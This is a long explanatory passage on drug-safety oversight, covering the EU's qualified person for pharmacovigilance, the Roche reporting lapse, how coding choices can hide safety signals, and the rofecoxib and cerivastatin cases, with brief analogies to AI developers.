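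The Japanese safety manager is weaker than the QPPV in one respect, because the ordinance doesn't give the manager a separate line to the regulator. It lists reports to the health minister among the measures that the safety manager drafts and the supervisor approves, though the company has to make the reports that the law requires whatever the supervisor thinks. In a dispute over a recall, the Japanese manager would leave a better written record, while the QPPV would find it easier to involve the authorities. A company could combine the written record with a separate line to the regulator, and so could an AI developer that appointed an equivalent officer.

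### The Roche case

In June 2012 EMA announced that British inspectors had found serious gaps in the safety reporting of Roche, a Swiss drug company. Roche had received about 80,000 reports through a US patient programme but had not evaluated whether to pass them on to EU regulators as suspected side effects. Of these, 15,161 were reports of deaths.

The 15,161 deaths were not necessarily caused by Roche's drugs. The programme helped patients with insurance and arranged shipments of their medicine, so its staff recorded every death among participants, whatever the cause. EMA didn't know whether the patients had died of their disease or because of a drug. The reports concerned products of Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, whose products include cancer treatments, according to Wise (2012), in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*. Many deaths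 would be expected among cancer patients even if the drugs were working well.

The figure of 80,000 may also be too high. Roche soon gave EMA a lower number, which the authorities still had to verify, and some of the reports might already have reached regulators through the patients' doctors. The inspectors also found problems with Roche's evaluation and reporting of about 23,000 suspected side effects from its own reporting systems and 600 from clinical trials. A Roche spokesman told Chemistry World that the failure wasn't intentional.

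#### Where was the QPPV?

Roche had to have a QPPV at the time. The current rules took effect in July 2012, after the inspection, but the older guidance was similar. According to a training presentation from the Drug Information Association, it required companies to give the QPPV sufficient authority and access to all relevant sources of information, including business partners. Under that guidance, Roche's QPPV should have been able to find out about the American programme and ask for its reports.

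But Wise notes that the reports weren't in Roche's global safety database. It isn't publicly known whether the QPPV was unaware of them or knew about them and couldn't get anyone to assess them. EMA's 2012 announcement doesn't mention the QPPV, and EMA's *Infringement procedure against Roche* explains that the agency treats information from this kind of investigation as confidential.

The lesson of the case depends on whether the QPPV knew about the problem. If not, more authority, even the power to halt sales, wouldn't have helped. Roche would have needed a reliable way to find every programme that might receive reports of side effects, including those run by staff who thought their job was to handle insurance. If the QPPV knew but couldn't get the problem fixed, the role's "sufficient authority" was not enough. In either case, the problem became public because of a routine inspection.

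#### The investigation and its outcome

EMA required Roche to evaluate every report from the programme and to submit a plan to prevent a repeat. Regulators then reviewed the 19 medicines involved. *EMA Investigation into Roche Adverse Event Reporting Failures Finds No New Risks* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that they found some side effects Roche hadn't previously told them about, but nothing that called for a withdrawal or new advice to patients. Nobody could have known this without reading the missing reports.

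The legal case took much longer. EMA opened an infringement procedure in October 2012 at the European Commission's request. According to Gaffney, Roche faced a fine of up to 5% of its revenue for the preceding year. EMA finished its first report in April 2014, the Commission sent the file back for more work in July 2015, and EMA delivered its final report in July 2016. According to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the Commission closed the case in December 2017 because Roche's remedial work had satisfied it. Roche accepted all the inspection findings.

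The European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017) says in its headline that the case ended "without penalty". Rewarding a company that fixes its mistakes has some merit. But other companies could conclude that 80,000 unassessed reports brought Roche five years of legal trouble and no fine, which might not persuade a reluctant executive to fund the safety department properly.

### Evidence on whether the role works

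Inspections provide the best available evidence on QPPVs' actual position. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* covers 36 inspections of companies that sold medicines and one of a contractor, all between April 2016 and March 2017. Inspectors made six "critical" findings, the most serious grade, and 150 "major" ones.

One critical finding concerned a company that failed to keep a QPPV permanently available. It had switched from one safety contractor to another and could no longer access its records. The old contractor was still doing some of the safety work after its contract had ended, without supervision from the company. The company had also never audited its safety system and had no plans to do so.

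More than three years after Roche's announcement, which had been widely reported in the industry, another company had much the same weakness. Its central safety staff had no way of knowing which patient support programmes were running, so they couldn't give the QPPV a list of programmes to oversee. The company already knew about problems with these programmes and hadn't fixed them.

#### Outsourced QPPVs

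EMA allows a company to outsource any of its safety work, including the job of QPPV, but the company remains responsible for that work. One QPPV can serve several companies. Small companies may have no realistic alternative, since they can't all employ a full-time expert who can be reached at night.

The arrangement depends on the company keeping an outsider informed, and MHRA found that some companies didn't. Major findings about supervision of the safety system rose from one in 2015–16 to seven in 2016–17. They included cases of companies failing to support their QPPV, particularly when the QPPV worked for a contractor. One company neither informed nor consulted its outside QPPV when it bought a significant number of product licences or handed critical safety work to a different contractor. A QPPV who isn't told about such changes can hardly influence the system.

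The increase doesn't prove that QPPVs were losing authority. Extra inspections can't explain it, because MHRA carried out only two more than the year before. But the numbers are small, and the agency says inspectors may classify similar problems under different topics. Nine of the 37 inspections followed up earlier critical findings or specific concerns, so the companies weren't a random sample.

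Reports from other years suggest that problems recur but don't show how common they are. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2013 2014* has a separate category for QPPV problems, which made up a small share of 192 major findings. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2015 2016* lists oversight by the QPPV or the company among the critical failings. MHRA made at least two findings of some kind at each of its 32 inspections in 2021–22, so perfect compliance seems to be rare.

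Inspectors are also better at catching a missing QPPV than a powerless one. They can establish that a company didn't tell its QPPV about an acquisition, but it's much harder to show that a QPPV stopped raising concerns after losing several arguments.

#### Personal liability

EU penalties fall mainly on the company. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains that the EU's penalty rules let the Commission fine marketing authorisation holders, but only over medicines approved through the central procedure. National laws may add penalties for individuals, so a QPPV's risk of being personally penalised can depend on the country.

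Personal liability would give QPPVs a strong reason to insist on seeing the evidence, and a good justification for refusing if a manager asked them to drop a concern. But it could lead them to report every trivial concern to protect themselves, or discourage good candidates from taking the job. It would also be unfair to punish a QPPV for failing to act on reports that the company never passed on.

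#### Surveys and comparisons

Surveys provide little further evidence about QPPVs' authority. An Italian survey, *The evolution of the Pharmacovigilance department in the pharmaceutical industry*, found that other departments' view of safety staff still needs to improve, and that there was potential to align safety work more closely with business objectives. Such alignment might bring the department more respect and money, but it's also close to what the Japanese ministry was trying to prevent.

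The multinational drug companies in *Matching safety to access*, a case study of drug safety in Kenya, each had one person in charge of safety for more than 25 countries. Kenya did not yet require companies to employ safety staff, though the government was considering a law that would. One interviewee covered 42 countries, and another had written to the regulator to say that a dedicated person in every country was impossible. The researchers argue that such arrangements impede patient safety. That is plausible, but the number of countries alone doesn't show it, since one QPPV can cover all 27 EU countries, though with far more staff and better reporting systems to rely on.

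No study seems to have compared companies with and without a QPPV on how quickly they detect harms or how many patients their medicines hurt. Such a study would be difficult in the EU, where every company selling medicines must have one. Comparing the years before and after the 2012 rules wouldn't isolate the QPPV's effect either, because the EU changed its reporting, auditing and record-keeping requirements at the same time. A country that introduced the role in stages, perhaps starting with the largest companies, would provide a better test.

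## How do reports of harm become a safety signal and then a decision?

The QPPV and the regulators can act only on harms they know about, and that depends on how people judge each report. Company staff decide whether to log it, which medical term fits it, how serious the harm was and whether the drug could have caused it. Regulators then search large numbers of reports for patterns. They can overrule many of the company's later judgements, but they can't assess a report that nobody logged, and they may overlook one filed under the wrong term.

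In an invented example, a woman in Lyon starts taking an arthritis drug sold in both Europe and the United States. Three weeks later her skin turns yellow and she spends two nights in hospital, where tests show that some of her liver tissue has died. She stops taking the drug and recovers. The drug's label mentions hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, but not tissue death. Her doctor emails the company about the case.

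### What the company does with a report

First, someone at the company has to recognise the email as a report. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires companies to record every suspected reaction they learn of, from anywhere in the world. Under the European Commission's revised rules, a report must have at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a medicine before it is passed on.

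The doctor's email has all four, but a passing remark to a sales representative about "a patient with liver trouble" may not. Someone then has to call the doctor for the missing details. The directive requires companies to collect this follow-up information, but a representative who would rather not know can easily put off the call. Reports can also get stuck at this stage without anyone making a decision about them, as 80,000 reports at Roche did.

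#### Choosing a term

Staff then translate the doctor's words into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so that computers can count similar cases. Regulators in the EU and the US use it. The woman's doctor wrote "liver damage, some necrosis". A coder could reasonably pick the term for tissue death, but a hurried one might pick hepatitis or something vaguer.

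One set of 55,177 American reports from the first half of 2025 contained 9,168 different event terms, so two honest coders could easily file the same illness under different terms. A coder who hoped the drug was safe might consistently choose the milder of two plausible terms, and each choice would look defensible on its own. One partial remedy would be to hide the drug's name from coders, who don't usually need it to choose the right term.

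#### Judging seriousness

The main American reporting rule, 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), defines a serious event as one that causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important medical events can also count if the patient might need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. This last category depends on medical judgement, so it leaves the most room for someone to favour a convenient answer.

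The woman's hospital stay makes her case serious. But her doctor might have written "not serious" because she recovered within two weeks, and a company could copy that assessment.

After Japan's national drug agency checked how companies were monitoring their products, the health ministry (MHLW) issued a warning to the industry on 2 December 2013. MHLW's *Good Vigilance Practice Ordinance to be complied by Marketing Authorization Holders* (2013) describes companies that appeared to rely only on the opinion of the reporting doctor or other health professional, and so failed to pass on reactions that met the legal definition of serious. The ministry told companies that the final judgement was theirs, even if the doctor disagreed, and that they should consider the patient's symptoms, other illnesses and outcome.

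Deferring to the doctor sometimes guards against company bias. But doctors use "serious" in its everyday sense and may never have read the legal definition. A company can also use the rule as an easy excuse for not looking further. A better rule would let the company raise the doctor's grade but not lower it.

The ministry found a second problem that didn't depend on bias. Some companies paid contractors to process their reports, and after the contractors upgraded their software, some legally required reports never reached the authorities. MHLW told companies to ensure that upgrades didn't disrupt processing, whether in-house or at contractors. The notice doesn't give the number of companies or reports, so the scale of either problem is unclear. The ministry also criticised companies for being slow to get safety information from foreign firms selling the same ingredient.

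#### Judging cause

The Naranjo scale is a common way to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. It has ten questions, with points for each answer. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

The woman's illness began after she took the drug (2 points), improved when she stopped (1 point), and showed up in objective tests (1 point). If nothing else could explain it, the case gets another 2 points, for a total of 6, and the drug is a probable cause. But suppose she also drinks heavily, and it is debatable whether alcohol alone could have caused the damage. If the assessor decides it could, that answer subtracts a point instead of adding 2, so the total falls to 3 and the drug is only a possible cause.

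Even assessors with no stake in the answer find this question hard. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, tested an AI system that prepares evidence for a human scorer. They compared its results with expert consensus on 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 American reports. The final categories matched in 79.4% of pairs. Answers to the question about alternative causes matched 85.4% of the time, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.27. The junior assessor who drafted the expert scores also seems to have scored the AI's evidence, which could have inflated the agreement.

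American law limits the damage that a biased answer can do. A company must report a spontaneous case whether or not anyone thinks the drug was to blame, so the woman's drinking wouldn't excuse it from reporting. For patients in studies of drugs already on sale, the company has to send an urgent report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, so its own view of cause matters much more.

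### Reporting deadlines

In the EU, the deadline depends on whether the reaction was judged serious. In the US, it also depends on whether the reaction was judged "unexpected", meaning the drug's label doesn't list it.

| Type of reaction | EU deadline | US deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and not on the label | 15 days | 15 calendar days |
| Serious but on the label | 15 days | Next periodic report |
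| Not serious | 90 days, if it happened in the EU | Next periodic report |

The EU deadlines cover serious reactions anywhere in the world and run from the day after the company learns of the event. They come from the 2001 directive and should apply until about December 2028. Most of the replacement legislation applies from then, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

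In the United States, companies send periodic reports every quarter for the first three years after a drug's approval and every year after that. Quarterly reports are due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, and annual reports within 60 days of the anniversary of the approval. A report of harm that arrives on the first day of a quarter can therefore wait about four months before the company sends it on, and one that arrives at the start of a yearly period can wait 14 months.

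The coder's choice in the Lyon case has its first large effect here. American law treats liver tissue death as unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis, because tissue death is more severe. If the company codes the case as tissue death, it must tell the FDA within 15 days, even though the woman lives in France. If it codes the case as hepatitis, the reaction is on the label and the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. American periodic reports also leave out cases involving drugs sold abroad, so the company wouldn't have to send the FDA an individual report. The EU authorities would still get a report within 15 days, because European deadlines don't depend on the label, but it would use the milder term.

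The American approach makes some sense because the FDA gets the surprising cases first and doesn't have to pick them out of thousands of reactions it already knows about. But it also makes the company's classification of each case more important.

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep the records or file the reports the rule requires. The rule is also meant to make honest reporting easier, since filing a report isn't an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company can still deny that it did.

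### The shared databases

The company sends the woman's case to EudraVigilance, the EU database. National regulators also send in reports, under the same 15- and 90-day deadlines, so patients and doctors can report to a regulator instead of the company. If the woman's doctor had written to the French regulator, the company would have had no say in how to code the case.

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which now holds the data from FAERS, the database it had used for drug reports since 2012. The agency says it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases, which covered drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. FAERS received more than 2 million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to Lopez and colleagues.

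AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which should help outside researchers check the FDA's work. The FDA planned to add the remaining products by the end of May 2026, but its page still describes the system as being implemented.

### How a coding choice can hide a signal

Nobody can read 2 million reports and remember them all, so analysts use statistics to decide where to look. The usual approach is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. One of the simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

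PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of the drug's reports that name the event, and *b* is the number of its other reports. The letters *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose the arthritis drug has 1,000 reports, of which 30 name liver tissue death.

| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis drug | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
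| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 199,000 | 200,000 |

The event makes up 3% of the drug's reports and 0.5% of the reports for other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6. Analysts commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three cases, and this drug easily meets both criteria.

If the company's staff had coded 21 of the 30 cases under another term, nine would remain, or 0.9% of the drug's reports, and the ratio would fall to 1.8. The drug would then be below the threshold, even though the same 30 people had liver damage.

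A different test gives the same result. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2012), which the agency has since replaced, gives the example of flagging a drug when the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval is above 1. The drug is flagged with 30 cases, where the 95% interval runs from about 4.2 to 8.6, but not with nine, where it runs from about 0.9 to 3.5.

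The 21 missing cases might create a signal under their new term, but not if that term is common enough. Suppose they were coded as "malaise", which already accounts for 5% of reports for this drug and for others. The drug would have 71 reports of malaise instead of 50, a ratio of 1.4. Even an analyst who combined the two terms would get a ratio of only about 1.5, because so many people report malaise for other reasons. A vague term therefore hides a signal better than a specific one, and a coder can say that the doctor's description was vague. Anyone sorting AI incident reports into categories could hide a pattern the same way.

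Regulators know that these statistics can miss things. EMA told analysts to read the individual reports as well, and noted that a single case of something as grave as a liver transplant can be enough to raise a signal. The agency also keeps a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA's *Signal management* explains that regulators give these special attention whatever the statistics show. The list is useful, but it consists of MedDRA terms, so it would also miss a case coded as malaise. To catch that case, someone would have to read the doctor's original description without any statistical signal to prompt them.

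### From a signal to a decision

Analysts use a high ratio only to decide where to look. The next step in the EU is validation, in which they check whether the reports contain enough evidence to justify further work. They consider how many cases there are, when the symptoms began, whether patients got better after stopping the drug, and whether something else could explain the illness. They also check whether the problem is already known.

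That last check gives staff with a stake in the drug another chance to dismiss a signal. A company could argue that liver damage isn't new because its label already mentions hepatitis. But under EMA's 2012 guideline, a known reaction can still produce a new signal if it turns out to be more frequent, longer-lasting or more severe than the label suggests. The agency also wanted companies and regulators to record why they rejected a signal, so that someone could reopen the question if more cases arrived.

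Once a national regulator or EMA has validated a signal that needs further analysis, the responsible authority has up to 30 days to confirm it. EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, then decides how urgent the signal is and assesses whether the drug caused the reported harm. It can conclude that nothing more is needed for now, or ask the company for further data or a new study. It can also recommend a change to the label, a wider review of the drug, or urgent restrictions on its use. The committee must also consider whether patients have good alternatives to the drug.

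The company supplies much of the evidence for this assessment, including its own review of the cases. A company that wanted to protect the drug could define "liver damage" narrowly, or emphasize every patient who drank alcohol. But regulators have their own access to EudraVigilance and can repeat the search. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* states that companies are also expected to use EudraVigilance data, not just their own files, when they validate and evaluate signals. Since 2025, though, only regulators have had a duty to monitor that database continuously.

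The FDA follows a similar process and publishes its suspicions earlier than a cautious company would like. American law requires it to post a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risks from its database. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that a listing doesn't mean the drug has the risk, only that the agency is looking into it. Each entry stays up until the FDA or the company acts, or the FDA decides that no action is necessary. Publishing the list may frighten some patients unnecessarily, but it makes it harder for anyone to let a signal go unaddressed without others noticing.

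### What reports can't show

Most harms never enter these databases. In *Gap in Safety Detection*, Pkhakadze (2026) estimates that voluntary reporting captures 5–10% of serious reactions. The figure is rough, and the real share must vary widely between drugs and reactions. A doctor who sees a rash after giving penicillin, for example, has little reason to report it.

The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues in *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, that attempts to increase reporting fail because they ignore what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He disagrees with the obvious explanation for low reporting, that doctors are busy. He proposes making it easier to document side effects in the patient's electronic record, where the information would help with treatment. This seems right to me, but such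 records would help regulators only if someone passed the information on.

Patients can fill some of the gap by reporting side effects themselves. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) asks them to do so even if they aren't sure the medicine was responsible, or if the leaflet already lists the problem.

Under-reporting distorts the PRR because people fail to report some kinds of event more often than others. Publicity makes this worse. After a news story about a drug, people report problems they would otherwise have ignored, which can make a harmless drug look dangerous. Publicity can also hide a real signal. Suppose a television programme links the arthritis drug to headaches, and 2,500 people report headaches. The drug now has 3,500 reports, the 30 liver cases make up less than 0.9% of them, and the PRR falls from 6 to 1.7, even though every report is coded correctly.

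The biggest gap is that the databases don't record how many people took the drug. If the 30 liver reports represent 5–10% of the real cases, there were between 300 and 600 cases. If 100,000 patients took the drug, the rate would be roughly one in 170 to one in 330, which would be alarming for an arthritis drug. If 10 million took it, the rate would be 100 times lower.

Companies know more than anyone else about how widely their drugs are used. The EU requires their periodic safety reports to include sales volumes, any prescription data they hold, and an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. Safety staff therefore need figures from the sales department, even where the law makes safety staff independent of that department. But sales figures don't show who took the drug, for how long, or what happened to them.

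### Counting the people who took the drug

Active surveillance fills this gap. Investigators start with records of everyone who received a drug and count how many later became ill, instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system works this way. The insurance and health records stay with the organisations that hold them, and the FDA sends each organisation the same analysis to run, then combines the results.

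The blood thinner dabigatran shows why the number of users matters. It went on sale in the US in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, a much older drug, for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Both drugs can cause dangerous bleeding. The FDA soon received many reports of serious and fatal bleeding in people taking dabigatran, and the reports alone made it look worse than warfarin. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report cases of it.

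The FDA next used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs, as agency officials described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. Dabigatran users had 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of use, against 3.5 for warfarin users. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. Dabigatran's rates were less than half of warfarin's, which suggested that it had drawn so many reports at least partly because it was new.

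In 2014 the FDA published a larger study, which covered more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over and compared similar patients more carefully. Bleeding inside the skull was again much rarer with dabigatran, at 3.3 cases per 1,000 person-years against 9.6 with warfarin. But stomach and bowel bleeding was more common, at 34.2 against 26.5. The first analysis had been right about bleeding inside the skull but, at least for older patients, wrong about stomach and bowel bleeding. The FDA still judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, so it left the label unchanged.

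Even with a denominator, someone has to choose which patients to compare, which billing codes count as a bleed, and how long to follow people after their last tablet. An analyst with an interest in the result could make each of these choices in the drug's favour, much as a coder could with individual reports. Insurance records also show only that a patient collected a prescription, not that the patient took it.

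The dabigatran studies had some protection from this because the regulator ran them. In Europe, regulators can instead make the company run and pay for a safety study. The European Commission's revised rules require the company to enter the study plan in EMA's register before it starts collecting data, and to add a summary of the results within a month of finishing the final report. A company can still design a weak study, but it can't easily hide a change it made to the plan after seeing the results.

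## What went wrong when drug companies had warnings about products they were selling?

Companies had warnings about four drugs they were selling: the painkiller rofecoxib, the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, and rosiglitazone and benfluorex, which doctors prescribed to people with diabetes. In each case, someone had good reason to worry years before sales stopped or fell. Missing reports explain only part of the delay. Sometimes the regulator already had the raw numbers, but the company withheld or explained away the analysis that showed what they meant.

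Much of the evidence from inside the companies came out through lawsuits, and some of the researchers who published it had worked as paid experts for the plaintiffs. Most of the suits ended in settlements, which don't establish who was right.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib in May 1999 under the name Vioxx. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause fatal stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped its drug would treat arthritis without that risk. The drug earned more than $2.5 billion a year, according to *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021), a strongly critical history.

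The first clear warning came in March 2000 from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran. In it, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or twice the dose of rofecoxib approved for osteoarthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen (an almost fivefold difference before rounding). Merck had also excluded people with serious heart disease, so the danger to ordinary patients could have been greater.

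Merck disclosed this result to its investigators in March, sent the data to the FDA and published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November. But the article made the problem easy to miss. It gave the stomach risk of rofecoxib relative to naproxen and reversed the comparison for heart attacks, so a fivefold increase with rofecoxib appeared as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen.

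#### Did naproxen protect the heart?

The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so its results could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck chose the second explanation and maintained it publicly, according to *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Richard Reynolds, et al* (2023), an account of the investors' lawsuit that followed.

Merck's explanation had some basis, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, somewhat as aspirin does. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial* reports that a later pooled analysis of 11 observational studies found a reduction of about 14%. Some studies since then have found more heart trouble among naproxen users. FDA reviewer Shari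 Targum had already pointed out in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation.

In a September 2001 warning letter quoted in CBS News' *Why Merck Will Win Its Vioxx Supreme Court Case*, the FDA accused Merck of a promotional campaign for Vioxx that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". Yet the agency only required Merck to add precautions to the label and never asked for a new safety trial, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

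#### The deaths in the dementia trials

Merck was also testing whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and these trials did have placebo groups. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from the litigation to reconstruct what Merck knew about those trials.

On 8 April 2001 a Merck statistician combined the deaths from two trials of rofecoxib, 091 and 078. Of the 1,069 people assigned to rofecoxib, 34 had died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 2.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. Three months later Merck sent the FDA a safety report with different totals.

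| Trial | Merck's internal count, April 2001 (rofecoxib v placebo) | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 (rofecoxib v placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| 091 | 13 v 3 | 14 v 8 |
| 078 | 21 v 9 | 15 v 9 |
| Both | 34 v 12 | 29 v 17 |

The statistician had used an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts people in the group they were assigned to even if they stop taking the drug. The report to the FDA used a different rule for each trial. For trial 091, it included deaths up to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. For trial 078, it left out people who died more than 14 days after their treatment ended, and the total had six fewer rofecoxib deaths but the same number of placebo deaths.

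Either rule is defensible on its own. A long window includes delayed harms, and a short one avoids attributing to the drug something that happened long after the patient stopped taking it. It's harder to think of a scientific reason for using the long window in one trial and the short one in the other, and both choices narrowed the gap.

The FDA noticed an excess of deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety monitoring board and ethics committees knew about it, and whether they thought Trial 078 should continue. Merck answered that 078 had no such board. It hadn't told the ethics committees either, because it saw no safety issue and thought the differences were most consistent with chance. The trial ran for about two more years, during which roughly 20 more people died on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003. When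 Merck's researchers and their co-authors published the trials in 2004 and 2005, they reported the deaths without a statistical test and called the drug "generally well tolerated".

Merck replied in a press release that the charge of misrepresenting the deaths was "just plain wrong" and that it had given the FDA complete mortality data. It added that the criticism came from consultants to the lawyers suing it. That was true of Kronmal but not of Psaty, who had taken no part in the rofecoxib cases. According to CBS News' *Vital Vioxx Details 'Manipulated'*, the company also said it had found no pattern linking the deaths to the drug, and that some were due to car accidents, poisonings and infections.

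Merck's random assignment of patients weakens the point about car accidents, because unrelated deaths should have been about equally common in both groups. Kronmal's own count, which ran to the end of the trials, also showed a difference in deaths from heart disease, with 21 on rofecoxib and six on placebo. Merck may be right that the FDA eventually received reports of every death, but the analysis that made the danger clear arrived about two years late.

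#### Withdrawal

APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, settled the matter because it compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, against 26 on placebo. According to *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006), the safety monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after VIGOR.

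In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits from people who said rofecoxib had harmed them. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling decided only that investors had sued in time, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules Vioxx fraud suit may proceed* (2010) explains, though it is sometimes cited as a finding against the company. In 2011 Merck agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The conviction did not concern how Merck had handled the deaths.

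#### Would different rules have helped?

Keeping safety staff independent of sales would probably not have been enough. Merck Research Laboratories, Merck's research arm, replied that there was no safety issue. A rule like Japan's or Germany's wouldn't have separated those researchers from the people judging the deaths.

Disclosure would have helped more. Outside cardiologists were able to publish a warning in August 2001 because the FDA had released data from VIGOR. If they had also seen the April analysis of the dementia trials, they would have had evidence from a comparison with a placebo, and Merck's naproxen theory would have been much harder to defend.

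The power to order a study might have helped most. *Postmarketing Surveillance*, a *JAMA* editorial by Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis, cites a pooled analysis showing that by the end of 2000 the rofecoxib trials together already pointed to a relative risk of 2.30 for cardiovascular events, with an interval from 1.22 to 4.33. That was a strong reason to order a trial designed to measure heart risk. At the time, the FDA could require studies after approval for only a few kinds of product. Congress gave it broader powers in 2007, after the rofecoxib scandal exposed disputes inside both the agency and Merck.

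### Cerivastatin

Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States in February 1998 as Baycol, the sixth statin on the market. Statins lower cholesterol, but Baycol's highest initially approved dose lowered it only about as much as the lowest dose of a rival, atorvastatin. Bayer therefore sought approval for higher doses.

All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys, sometimes fatally. In *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004) used exhibits from a Texas trial to compare what Bayer knew about this risk with what doctors knew. All four researchers had been experts for people suing Bayer, and they acknowledge that the exhibits may give an incomplete picture.

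#### Seven reports in a hundred days

By 28 May 1998, about 100 days after the launch, Bayer had seven reports of rhabdomyolysis or similar muscle damage. Six came from the United States, and five of those six patients were also taking gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug.

Bayer's documents suggest that only about 1.5% of cerivastatin users also took gemfibrozil. If the combination made no difference, the chance that exactly five of six cases would involve it is 6 × 0.015⁵ × 0.985, or about one in 220 million. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because doctors already knew that gemfibrozil could cause trouble with another statin and may have been quicker to report such cases, but this can't plausibly explain such long odds.

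A short experiment could have tested the suspected interaction between gemfibrozil and cerivastatin within weeks. Outside researchers eventually ran one, giving ten people gemfibrozil or a placebo for three days and then a single dose of cerivastatin. Gemfibrozil raised the amount of cerivastatin in the blood more than fivefold, so a 0.3 mg dose acted like 1.7 mg, over twice the highest dose the FDA ever approved. In December 1999, Bayer's committee on adverse events recommended studying the interaction. The committee discussed the results in April 2001, almost three years after the first reports, and Bayer never published the results.

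In July 1998 Bayer added rhabdomyolysis to the label, which advised doctors to avoid combining statins with drugs like gemfibrozil. It strengthened the wording in May 1999 and ruled out the combination that December. But gemfibrozil users still made up 63% of confirmed cases in the six months before the period of the announcement, 70% during it and 62% afterwards. These are shares of cases, not prescriptions, but they suggest that many doctors either hadn't read the new label or weren't following it.

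#### Higher doses

In July 1999 Bayer learned the results of a trial of 1.6 mg, twice the dose it hoped to sell. About 12% of patients had severe rises in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, and some had symptoms. Company scientists concluded that testing this dose widely would be unacceptable. On 2 August Bayer's communication committee for the drug agreed not to publish the trial because so many patients were affected. Seven weeks later Bayer asked the FDA to approve the 0.8 mg dose, and the agency did so in July 2000.

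The company was sensible to drop the 1.6 mg dose, but much less sensible to keep the result from doctors. In some of their patients, gemfibrozil could raise the amount of drug in the blood from a small dose to the level expected from 1.6 mg.

Bayer's scientists also studied patients who took cerivastatin without gemfibrozil. In March 2000 they reported internally that the drug "substantially elevates risk for rhabdomyolysis compared with other statins". In one of their comparisons, the reporting rate was 20 times that of atorvastatin. Psaty and colleagues praised the quality of this work but found no sign that Bayer had published it or sent it to regulators.

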